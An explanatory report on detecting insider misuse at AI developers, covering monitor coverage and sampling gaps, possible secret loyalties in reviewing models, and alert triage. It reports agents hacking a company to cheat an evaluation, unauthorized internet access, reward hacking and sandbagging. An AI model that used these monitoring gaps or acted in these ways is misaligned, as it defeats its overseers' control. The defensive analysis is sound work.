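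*Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from Prague University of Economics and Business, describes Honsová and colleagues' analysis of 124 studies, which found no clear overall effect of executives' narcissism on company performance. The results depended heavily on how narcissism was measured. Studies using executives' own answers often showed weak or even negative links with performance, while ratings by other people suggested small positive ones. These findings concern performance rather than misconduct, but a company that can't measure a trait reliably can't use it to detect misconduct.

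Narcissism would not be a useful alert even if it were strongly associated with planning a covert power grab. If the trait were three times as common among plotters as among their colleagues, and two of the example company's employees were plotters, a narcissistic employee would still have only about a 0.15% chance of being one of them.

### Inferring personality and mood from messages

A company could try to measure these traits without giving anyone a test. Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues (2013), in *Psychosocial Modeling of Insider Threat Risk*, inferred personality from the words in email samples. Smith School of Business' *When Narcissism Is a CEO's Kryptonite* describes a simpler method. Researchers calculated what share of the first-person pronouns in chief executives' answers on earnings calls were singular, such as "I" instead of "we". Executives with higher scores did more opportunistic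 trading in their own company's stock.

Pronoun use has been linked to questionable conduct by leaders, but it depends on the task as well as the speaker. An executive who types "summarize this contract" uses no pronouns, and a researcher who works alone has little reason to write "we". Analysts who measured pronoun use in prompts would probably learn more about people's jobs than about their characters.

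Sentiment analysis estimates whether a text is positive or negative, or expresses a particular emotion such as anger. Older software counts words from lists, while a language model can classify a whole message in context. Either could track the average tone of a person's messages and raise an alert when that tone becomes much angrier.

Some saboteurs would have triggered such an alert. Keeney and colleagues describe a technician who emailed his employer that he would do an assigned job "with very little effort and no attention to detail". He wrote to a relative and a former coworker that he intended to harm the company, and after resigning he deleted its billing system. But he was unusual, because although 58% of the saboteurs expressed negative feelings or an interest in causing harm, most of those did so aloud. Only 12% of them did so by email, which is about 7% of all the saboteurs. People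 write far more messages at work now, so that share would probably be higher today, but text monitoring would still miss some conversations.

Prompts to an AI system are even weaker evidence of how someone feels about their employer. An engineer may swear at an agent that has broken the same test four times, and someone writing in a second language may sound curt. A dangerous request can also be polite. The most serious invented prompt in the labeling guide is a request for a model that puts the chief executive's interests first and hides this from auditors, and it contains no anger. The company should examine what the user is asking for, and include direct threats in that review whatever their tone.

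### Staff whom the signs would wrongly mark

Several of the signs can indicate illness or disability as easily as danger. Shaw and Sellers give depression and anxiety as examples of predisposing conditions, and their summary of Manning's predispositions includes gender identity disorder. Greitzer and colleagues define disengagement to include someone who is withdrawn, keeps to themselves and avoids meetings, which could describe an autistic engineer, a grieving parent or a person who works best alone. An employee with unexplained absences may be getting medical treatment and have chosen not to tell a manager.

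Shaw and Sellers count emigration from, or family visits to, places associated with adversaries as potential indicators of insider risk. At a company that recruits researchers from many countries, such a rule would raise some people's scores because of where their parents live.

Using personality and workplace stress as warning signs puts dissenting staff at risk, as a biased labeling guide does. Managers could record a critic of company policy, including a whistleblower, as disgruntled, confrontational and unwilling to accept criticism, and each label would raise the person's risk score.

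Greitzer and colleagues note that US disability law restricts the use of clinical tests to identify employees' mental disabilities, and that the European Union protects workers' privacy more strongly than the United States does. Inferring depression from an employee's messages may not avoid these legal problems, since the company would be seeking the same private information without the employee's cooperation.

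Monitoring can also create grievances. Greitzer and colleagues cite research in which employees who resented surveillance became less committed to their work and sometimes retaliated. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and later hacked the company. He said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. His explanation may be self-serving, but it is a good reason for investigators to be careful how they treat people, particularly when most of those they question will be innocent.

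### Using the signs late or excluding them

Greitzer and colleagues would use these signs early. They cite research in which disgruntlement appeared one to 48 months before an attack, which could give an employer time to help. They also expect a consistent system to be fairer than individual managers' impressions. Both points have some merit, but an employer can help an unhappy employee without treating them as a possible attacker, and a consistent system can repeat the same errors about disabled staff.

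A more cautious option is to consult this information only after other evidence has justified an investigation. Suppose the example company's logs show that an engineer copied model weights without approval. If the engineer learned that morning that they were losing their job, the company has good reason to suspend their access within minutes instead of waiting for an explanation. Knowing about the dismissal also helps investigators plan a respectful conversation. The company uses the information only to decide how to respond, and the evidence of misuse still comes from the logs.

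Late use can still bias the reviewer. A reviewer who learns that someone is depressed may start to read ambiguous records as signs of guilt. The reviewer may also close an alert that deserved more work because a successful executive shows no debts, disputes or distress. This second error is especially serious when reviewers are looking for a covert power grab, because the people most likely to attempt one may look best on all of these measures.

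The better policy is to exclude personality, health and mood from detectors and from the ranking of alerts. The company would still monitor specific acts, such as threats, security violations and unapproved copying, whoever commits them. Once independent evidence justifies an investigation, investigators could ask human resources about a relevant event, such as a notice of dismissal, and record why they needed to know. They should not receive medical information or personality scores, and should never close a case because the person seems happy at work. Managers should be able to refer a distressed employee to counseling without creating a record in the monitoring system.

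## Reviewing usage logs with the developer's own frontier model

A company that ignores personality and mood has to judge people by what they asked for and what happened next. Transcripts contain both, but each of the example company's ten reviewers would have to read 200,000 sessions a day to cover them all. AI developers therefore use their own most capable models, often called frontier models, for most of the reading. The main weakness is that some of the people under review may have trained the model that reviews them.

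### From cheap screening to a human decision

A company can usually run only a lightweight check on every session, such as a keyword rule, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a model cheating on its task. Such probes may not work for insider misuse, because the model's internal activity can't contain evidence of a purpose that the user never revealed.

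A reviewing model then reads the full transcript of each session that the screening flagged and grades it against written criteria. If the transcript is inconclusive, an investigating agent gathers context, such as approvals, calendars, code history and the person's earlier sessions, and writes a summary of the evidence for and against misuse. A human reviewer reads the summary, checks the important records and decides what to do.

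Investigating what AI agents did can be expensive. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. The independent evaluator METR used AI agents to work out what had happened. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of file fragments. That is about $300 per transcript, though many were millions of tokens long.

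The following table uses invented costs to show how the stages might fit together at the example company.

| Stage | Sessions a day | Cost per session | Cost a day | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screening | 2,000,000 | $0.0002 | $400 | 1% |
| Reviewing model | 20,000 | $0.05 | $1,000 | 5% |
| Investigating agent | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 | 20% |
| Human reviewers | 200 | | | |

Sending every session to the reviewing model would cost $100,000 a day, and sending them all to the investigating agent would cost $10 million a day. But a session that the screening misses never reaches the later stages. For the 200 people who can start large training runs or change who has access to models, the company could skip the screening and send every session straight to the reviewing model. They produce about 100,000 sessions a day, so this would cost $5,000 a day.

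### OpenAI's monitoring in March and October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed each agent's actions and written reasoning after sessions ended. It looked for behavior that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

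IT Brief UK reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke the behavior that a system should catch. The rate was at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, or 0.01%, which is also the highest rate that the example company's reviewers could handle. A frontier model can therefore read a great many transcripts without overwhelming reviewers, but the alert count doesn't measure recall.

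OpenAI wants the layered system it described on October 29 to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, which is difficult if review starts only after a session has ended. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of the safety organization Redwood Research examined coverage in more detail. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and monitoring instructions, and they studied the system as it stood on July 21, before some changes already in progress.

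The coverage depended on which tool the agents used. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. METR estimated the share at roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty, for agents that reached the company's stronger models through a more general programming interface. "Eligible" means that the monitoring could have covered the traffic, so a model may have read a smaller share. Both figures concern agents, so they do not show how much OpenAI examines when an employee simply asks a model for advice.

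### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic samples some kinds of internal traffic much more heavily than others. The table below gives the sampling rates from ai.rud.is' reading of the company's August 2026 risk report. The last column is a calculation of the chance that the monitor reads at least one session with traces of misuse, if an employee's misuse leaves traces in 50 sessions of one kind. That chance is 1 − (1 − q)^50, where q is the share of sessions the monitor reads, chosen independently.

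| Internal traffic | Reviewing model | What it reads | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | All | 100% |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% | 92% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% | Almost 100% |
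| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 10% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 1% |

Low sampling rates are reasonable for studying how a model generally behaves. A model that tends to work around restrictions will probably do so in many sessions for many users, so a small sample will include some of them. An employee's misuse may occur in only a few dozen sessions, so sampling at the same rate will probably miss all of it. Even when the monitor reads one of those sessions, it may not recognize the misuse.

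About half of the text from agent software passes through the prompt-reading monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. About 50 sessions a week pass Anthropic's second-stage filter and go to researchers in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. That is far fewer than the 1,000 alerts a week the example company's reviewers can examine, so Anthropic's researchers should have time to read carefully. But they specialize in how models behave, and the number of sessions they receive doesn't show how many real problems the filter removed. Anthropic also acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and is easy to disable.

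### Judging the person who gives the instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly look for misbehaving AI agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment, but mentions misuse only under external deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists internal monitoring as one way to understand how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four groups, all of them things Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

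These systems might still catch some staff misconduct. The March version of OpenAI's monitor checked for violations of internal security rules, which an employee can cause an agent to break.

When reviewing customers' conversations, OpenAI has separated misbehavior by the model from misuse by the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes reasoning models that look for conversations in which users become unhappy, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. In one conversation, the user wanted a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. OpenAI would treat using the message to deceive someone as human misuse, which falls under a separate policy. The search found this conversation only because the user seemed distressed. An insider who got the help they wanted would probably seem satisfied, so the same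 search could miss them.

Suppose a director at the example company tells an agent to give the director's account permanent access to a model that doesn't refuse requests, and not to tell the access team. The agent complies. A monitor that checks whether the agent's actions match the director's wishes does not flag anything.

The reviewing model needs a different standard to judge the director, such as the labeling guide and the company's written access rules. It also has to read the director's prompts, which an output-only monitor doesn't receive, along with approvals and earlier sessions. The company would need to sample sessions by person as well as by type of traffic, so that it reviews enough from everyone with dangerous access, whichever tools they use.

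The reviewing model should assess separately whether the agent went beyond its instructions and whether the person had the authority to give them. If an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, the employee who started it may be innocent. A single risk score would hide this difference, and investigators might question the employee about a fault in the model.

Reviewing models can also fail to question the explanations they read. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The model might accept a director's explanation just as readily. The company can reduce this risk by requiring evidence from outside the transcript before it closes an alert based on an explanation. For example, if a director says that an access request was approved, the alert would stay open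 until the company found the approved request.

### Two searches of stored transcripts

Anthropic has twice used models to search very large collections of past transcripts. The first search followed the discovery that its biological-risk filters, and the recording of what they would have flagged, had been off for contractors. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the conversations Anthropic had kept. The second search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), concerned cybersecurity tests in which models reached the open internet without authorization.

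| Search | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | About 133 million | Exchanges that took place while the filters were off |
| Contractors | 62 | Flagged conversations that people read, after Anthropic set aside red-teaming |
| Contractors | 0 | Conversations in which readers found misuse that gave an attacker practical help |
| Internet access | About 481 million | Transcripts that software searched |
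| Internet access | 9.2 million | Transcripts that Anthropic marked for closer review |
| Internet access | 4 | Incidents, some of which involved several sessions |

In the contractor search, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 62 conversations, or about one for every 2 million exchanges, few enough for people to read them all in a day or two. The result is reassuring about those 62, but it does not prove that nobody misused the models, because people did not read the conversations the model did not flag. It also does not show that nobody tried, since a contractor could have asked for dangerous help and received a useless answer.

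Contractor screening was also weak. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many of the vendors who vetted the contractors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Keeping the raw transcripts was therefore important, because it let Anthropic apply a newer model to conversations its filters had missed.

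Excluding red-teaming transcripts from review makes sense when a company has hired people to ask dangerous questions. It is riskier in a search for insider misuse, because the staff who test dangerous capabilities also have some of the broadest access. The company should match each excluded transcript to an approved test instead of excluding everything from a particular team.

The first stage of the search for internet access marked 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. A mark meant only that a transcript needed closer examination. People could not have examined that many alone. The example company's ten reviewers, together reading 200 transcripts a day, would need 46,000 working days, or more than 180 years. Anthropic used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal activity, to work out what had happened.

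Dividing four by 9.2 million would not give the precision either, because one incident can involve many transcripts. In one of the four incidents, a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The 9.2 million and the 62 are also hard to compare, because the 9.2 million comes from an early stage of review and the 62 from the last stage before human reading.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. The fourth took place in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. That took about seven months even though contact with an outside computer is a fairly specific trace. A covert power grab might leave only a series of requests that each look ordinary, and in seven months the group behind it could have trained and released a model.

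### What benchmarks measure

Tests with known answers can measure how well models find misuse, although none of those below covers a covert power grab. *OrgForge-IT* simulates a company for 51 days. A conventional program generates the events, and language models only word the emails, messages and other documents, so the facts stay consistent across records. Of the 2,904 records, 106 are true signs of a threat, all from three employees. One carelessly leaves a password or similar secret in a description of code. Another is disgruntled and reads other departments' work tickets. The third steals data and impersonates colleagues, while deliberately keeping the tone of messages neutral.

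Ten models triaged the records seven days at a time and then gave verdicts. Eight had the same triage F1 of 0.80, but their verdict scores split between 0.80 and 1.0. These scores are coarse because there were only three culprits. If F1 is calculated per person, missing one culprit while accusing nobody innocent lowers it from 1.0 to 0.80.

Some models with identical verdict scores also created very different workloads. The number of innocent records they flagged during triage differed about a hundredfold, an even wider gap than between DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B.

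One of the benchmark's attacks is particularly relevant to AI agents. An attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account, so the log contains the victim's name. The better models cleared the victim, while the weaker ones noticed the attack but blamed the victim, much as a company might blame an engineer for what an agent did under the engineer's account. A system that reviews each person separately can't solve such a case, because the evidence is spread across two people's records.

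Requiring two signs before raising an alert excluded the careless employee, who left only one kind of evidence. That rule might suit a search for theft, but a single unapproved copy of model weights should trigger an alert. With loosely structured instructions, every model tested invented category names, while structured instructions helped smaller models detect the phone attack.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tests a way to reduce false alarms without training models on labeled examples. One language model reads ten events at a time and fills in a form with 17 warning signs. A second model reads a sequence of these forms and decides whether it shows an attack. In some versions, the first model is also given the three most similar sets of past events from the same person.

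Compared with the best earlier system that used language models, this raised F1 by 11.4 percentage points on the synthetic CERT data and by 31.5 points on PicoDomain, a dataset about hackers who work their way through a network. The earlier system had caught every attack but raised many false alarms. Seeing a person's history helped weaker models but made little difference to stronger ones. The structured forms would be useful to an AI developer because a reviewer could see which warning sign led to an alert.

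However, the CERT test used only records from 99 malicious employees, and 46% of the sets of events were malicious. The test included these employees' innocent activity but none from the roughly 1,900 innocent employees in the dataset. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the precision reflects this mixture rather than the real base rate. The system did improve on the earlier one in this test, but a company can't use the scores to predict how many of its innocent staff the system would flag.

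Hall and Thompson examined false alarms more directly, using transcripts in which people had labeled misbehavior by AI agents. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. That rate would produce 100,000 false alerts a day at the example company. They concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but that the models they could test were not suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, as it is when detecting a covert power grab.

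Stronger models tend to be better reviewers. Sheahan asked models to find misbehavior and rate its severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier o3, which did better than the still earlier o1, and the stronger models' ratings were also closer to those of human experts. This is a good reason for a company to use its newest model, and an in-house model also keeps confidential transcripts inside the company. But current leaders and researchers had the most opportunity to influence the newest model.

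### When the people under review control the reviewing model

The head of research at the example company may direct the training of the next reviewing model. A secret loyalty in that model could make it dismiss the head of research's sessions while reviewing everyone else's normally. Its overall test scores would hardly change, since one person accounts for about 500 of 2 million daily sessions. Someone who writes the model's instructions could achieve a similar effect by telling it to treat requests from certain people as authorized, which might look like a sensible way to reduce false alarms.

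Even an honest model may judge transcripts from its own company's models too leniently, a possibility that Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study. This bias would matter most when the company needs to decide whether an agent or an employee was at fault.

#### A second developer's model

Having a second model from another developer review the logs is the most direct protection against a secret loyalty, because an insider at one company is unlikely to control the training at both. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies still share many errors. Two models might therefore both mistake a suspicious contract for ordinary business, but they are much less likely to have both been trained to favor the same executive.

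If an alert requires the company's in-house model and the outside model to agree, an in-house model that is loyal to someone can block every alert about that person. If either model can raise an alert, an outside model that catches 80% of real cases still catches 80% of that person's. The outside model also has to read the original transcripts, because if it checked only the in-house model's alerts, it would miss any case the in-house model had not flagged.

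Letting either model raise an alert produces more false alarms, but the company could limit the outside model's review to the 200 people with the most dangerous access. Those people produce 100,000 sessions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would add at most about ten false alerts a day, or 5% of the reviewers' capacity.

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle to using a rival's model, since few developers would send a rival their training plans. A company could instead download a model with public weights and run it on its own computers. Its staff could tamper with that copy, but an outsider could check for this by comparing the copy's digital fingerprint with the public version's. The company should also check that the model will review the logs, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label them in Hall and Thompson's test.

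An older in-house model is a cheaper alternative. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic already uses Opus 4.6 for some monitoring and Opus 4.8 for the rest. A copy that predates an executive's arrival can't contain a loyalty that the executive arranged later, provided nobody has altered it. But an older model may review logs less well, and it doesn't protect against a loyalty arranged by a founder who was there from the start.

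#### Locked instructions

Locking the instructions means nobody can change them alone or without leaving a record. Two people approve each version, the company stores its fingerprint, and software compares the live version with the approved one before every review.

The lock has to cover the sampling rate, the alert threshold, the list of exempt accounts and the filter that removes false positives, as well as the instructions, because someone could weaken the review by changing any of them. Each transcript also contains text written by the person under review, so the reviewing model should treat everything in it as evidence and never as instructions.

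Locking the model's instructions preserves whatever the company approved, including a bad rule. If both approvers report to the chief executive, they may accept an exemption that an independent reviewer would reject. Locking also can't correct a loyalty in the model's weights, since a disloyal model can ignore good instructions.

#### Inference verification

Inference verification checks whether a given model produced a given output. The company saves the exact input, settings and verdict from each review. A separate team picks some reviews at random and runs them again on a trusted copy of the weights. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the new wording may not match the saved verdict exactly. The team can instead check whether the trusted copy would have been likely to produce the saved words.

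Suppose someone secretly replaces the verdicts on 50 sessions with verdicts from a more lenient model. Rechecking a random 1% of reviews gives about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50, and rechecking 5% raises this to 92%. Rechecking every verdict about the 200 people with the most dangerous access would include any replaced verdicts about them.

Verification, perhaps using Anthropic's prototype for linking outputs to model weights, is good protection against a swapped model or an altered verdict. However, if the approved weights contain a secret loyalty, the trusted copy will repeat the same biased verdict and the check will succeed. Verification also can't detect a transcript that nobody sent for review, so the company has to compare the number of reviews with the number of sessions.

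#### Outside examination of the reviewing model

Another approach is to examine the reviewing model itself. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organization Transluce to train an oversight model on a very large number of experiments on another model. A user could ask whether the model under study has a goal it would not admit to, and the oversight model would turn the question into a test that a person can run. This would help find a secret loyalty because the user wouldn't have to rely on the suspected model's answers.

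Transluce published the work as a plan in July 2026. Many of the proposed experiments involve reading or altering a model's internal activity, so the developer would have to grant outsiders deep access. The oversight model would also not be fully independent of the large developers. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 writes the test tasks and a Qwen model grades the replies.

Some outsiders are gaining access to developers' systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors could keep their own copies of the approved fingerprints, choose which verdicts to recheck and run a second model on the sessions of senior staff. They would need access to those sessions, and the executives they were checking might have the power to refuse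 it.

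## Sorting alerts without exhausting the reviewers

Outside assessors and second models can check the reviewing model, but people still decide what to do about the alerts that remain. The example company's ten reviewers can examine 200 alerts a day, at 24 minutes per alert, and nearly all of these will concern innocent staff. Reviewers need a fixed procedure because, after several hundred harmless alerts, they may be tempted to close the next one without examining it properly.

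### The steps of triage

The software should first combine alerts about the same person and the same task. If an engineer's 60 agents each copy part of a restricted dataset, and each copy triggers three detectors, one instruction could produce 180 alerts. A reviewer who receives them separately will probably read the first few and close the rest. But if the software combines all alerts about a person, an alert about a new kind of act may be added to a case that somebody has already closed, and reviewers may miss it.

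The software then adds context, such as the person's role, any matching approval and who gave it, and earlier alerts about the same person. Analysts waste a lot of time when this context is missing. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers for *99% False Positives*. One analyst described a surge of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't explain the traffic.

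The next step is to rank alerts by how much harm the act could do and how strong the evidence is. An AI developer should consider harm to anyone, whereas security teams often rank by harm to their own organization. In the training organization SANS's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 47% of respondents put potential business impact first. That makes sense for ransomware, but a covert power grab might not harm the company's business at all.

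The company assigns each case to a reviewer who understands the technical work but doesn't work with the person who triggered the alert. Managers should not judge reviewers by how many alerts they close, because that rewards speed whether or not the decisions are right. Some security centers do judge reviewers this way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported measure of these teams for ten years (Crowley, 2026).

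The reviewer then chooses one of three outcomes and records the reason.

| Outcome | When to choose it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Close | A record outside the transcript confirms an innocent explanation | The explanation and a link to that record |
| Watch | Nothing confirms an explanation, but there is no serious act and no second sign | The open question and a date, at most 90 days away, for answering it |
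| Investigate | No record explains a serious act, or several independent signs point the same way | The acts, the explanations already tested and the records to preserve |

Reviewers should not close a case because the person under review is senior or pleasant, or because time is short. An alert that nobody has reviewed should stay marked "unreviewed". If a monitoring period ends without explaining the alert, a second reviewer either refers the case for investigation or marks it "unexplained", which keeps its evidence in the person's running score. Closed cases should stay visible so that a later reviewer can notice if the same excuse has come up five times.

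The link to a record matters because reviewers often make the right decision but explain it wrongly. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at a European security center on six cases from their own workplace. The analysts' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. At least 44% of the answers combined a correct decision with a wrong or imprecise explanation. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The study was small and covered only one center, but it is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's written explanation as a fact about the employee.

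### How careless feedback hides real cases

The last step is to use the reviewers' decisions to improve the detectors. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a group of AI agents for triage, describes earlier systems that close harmless alerts automatically by imitating analysts' past decisions.

Suppose the example company trains such a system on 10,000 old alerts about unusual computing jobs. Ten of them concerned real misuse, but the reviewers recognized only five and closed the others by mistake. A system that closed every alert would agree with the reviewers 99.95% of the time. It would also make their mistakes permanent, because reviewers would stop seeing the alerts that could reveal them.

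Written exceptions can do the same damage more slowly. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public library of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a circumstance in which the rule no longer raises an alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the library for a type of attack.

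Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone added it. But it is easier to add an exclusion, which gets rid of a nuisance the same day, than to find out why an old one exists and whether anything still depends on it. A company's private rules may follow a different pattern, though their maintainers face the same temptation to add exclusions and leave them in place.

The company can limit the damage by separating three kinds of result. If the detector misread what happened, engineers should fix the detector. If it was right but the activity was approved, they should add an exception for that project only that expires when the approval does. If nobody found an explanation, they should never label the case as innocent in the training data. Reviewers should also keep receiving a random sample of the alerts the software would close.

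### What analysts meant by "99% false positives"

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". The 99% figure was one person's estimate, and it combined two different things.

Some alerts are mistaken. One interviewee had a customer that sold a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm about a database attack. Other alerts are correct but concern something harmless, which another interviewee called a "benign trigger". For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%.

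This distinction may explain why analysts in earlier research told interviewers that false positives were not a significant problem. They may have meant that their tools rarely made mistakes, even though most of the alerts did not reveal a real threat.

Field measurements also show many benign triggers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center had a nine-person security team and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which software handled automatically from 2020. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% concerned attacks that failed, and 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. The alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

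At an AI developer, benign triggers may make up an even larger share of alerts, because the people under review are allowed to use the systems. An alert that a researcher has removed a model's refusals may be accurate even when the removal was part of an approved safety test. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce such alerts, but it would also miss removals by people without approval. Better records of approvals would reduce the alerts without missing unapproved removals.

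### Evidence of alert fatigue

Recent surveys suggest that the workload is getting worse. In Lemon's survey, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) reports that teams spend an average of 14.1 hours a week on false positives. Nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, according to SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). These figures are self-reported, and security vendors paid for or sponsored the surveys.

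They also measure workload more than fatigue, which is the decline in attention and care that follows from it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes a more exact definition, in which fatigue begins when measures such as the share of alerts without a decision or the false-positive rate exceed what a site can tolerate. A company can track both, but it should not rely on them alone, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert after ten seconds would leave none undecided and wrongly accuse nobody.

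The retailer Target may have suffered from this kind of inattention in 2013, when attackers stole its customers' credit card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool flagged the attackers' software, and that a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. The staff may have distrusted the tool. However, an account written after a disaster can make an ignored alarm look more obvious than it was at the time.

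### Why people miss what they rarely see

Reducing the number of alerts would not solve the whole problem, because people miss rare things even when they have plenty of time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

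Experts in real workplaces make the same errors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had missed. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but doctors would presumably try harder in the clinic, where they believe a patient's life is at stake.

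Detection may be much worse when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If two people a year seriously misused the models at the example company, about one alert in 800 (0.12%) would be real, which is as rare as the items players usually missed.

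Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, or demand stronger evidence before they report something. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. In easy searches, people miss some targets because they press the wrong key, and they correct these errors if they get the chance, but such errors don't explain the misses in harder searches.

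All these experiments used pictures, while alert reviewers mostly read text and can look up other records, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Still, Evans and colleagues point out that doubting a very unlikely event is usually sensible. A reviewer who has never seen a covert power grab has good reason to expect the next alert to be innocent too.

A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier evidence that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

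### Planting test alerts

Airport security uses another remedy. Many countries require a system that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have found a fake one. The system is mainly used to train screeners and check their individual performance, but it might also keep them alert by making weapons seem less rare.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays. In a later version, students looked for both T and O. Adding displays with only one of the letters improved detection of that letter but not of the other.

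Chen and Howe got less encouraging results. They compared planting targets with having two people read every image. In their second experiment, which used shapes resembling tumors, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. People became more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and Chen and Howe advised against a trial in hospitals. They also note that the benefit of planting targets in a short burst fades within a few dozen images.

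Making reviewers more willing to mark an alert as concerning would still help triage somewhat, since doing so at the first look only leads to more reading. The example company could plant 20 test alerts among the 200 its reviewers read each day. A tenth of the alerts would then deserve concern, but the company would lose a tenth of its capacity to review real ones.

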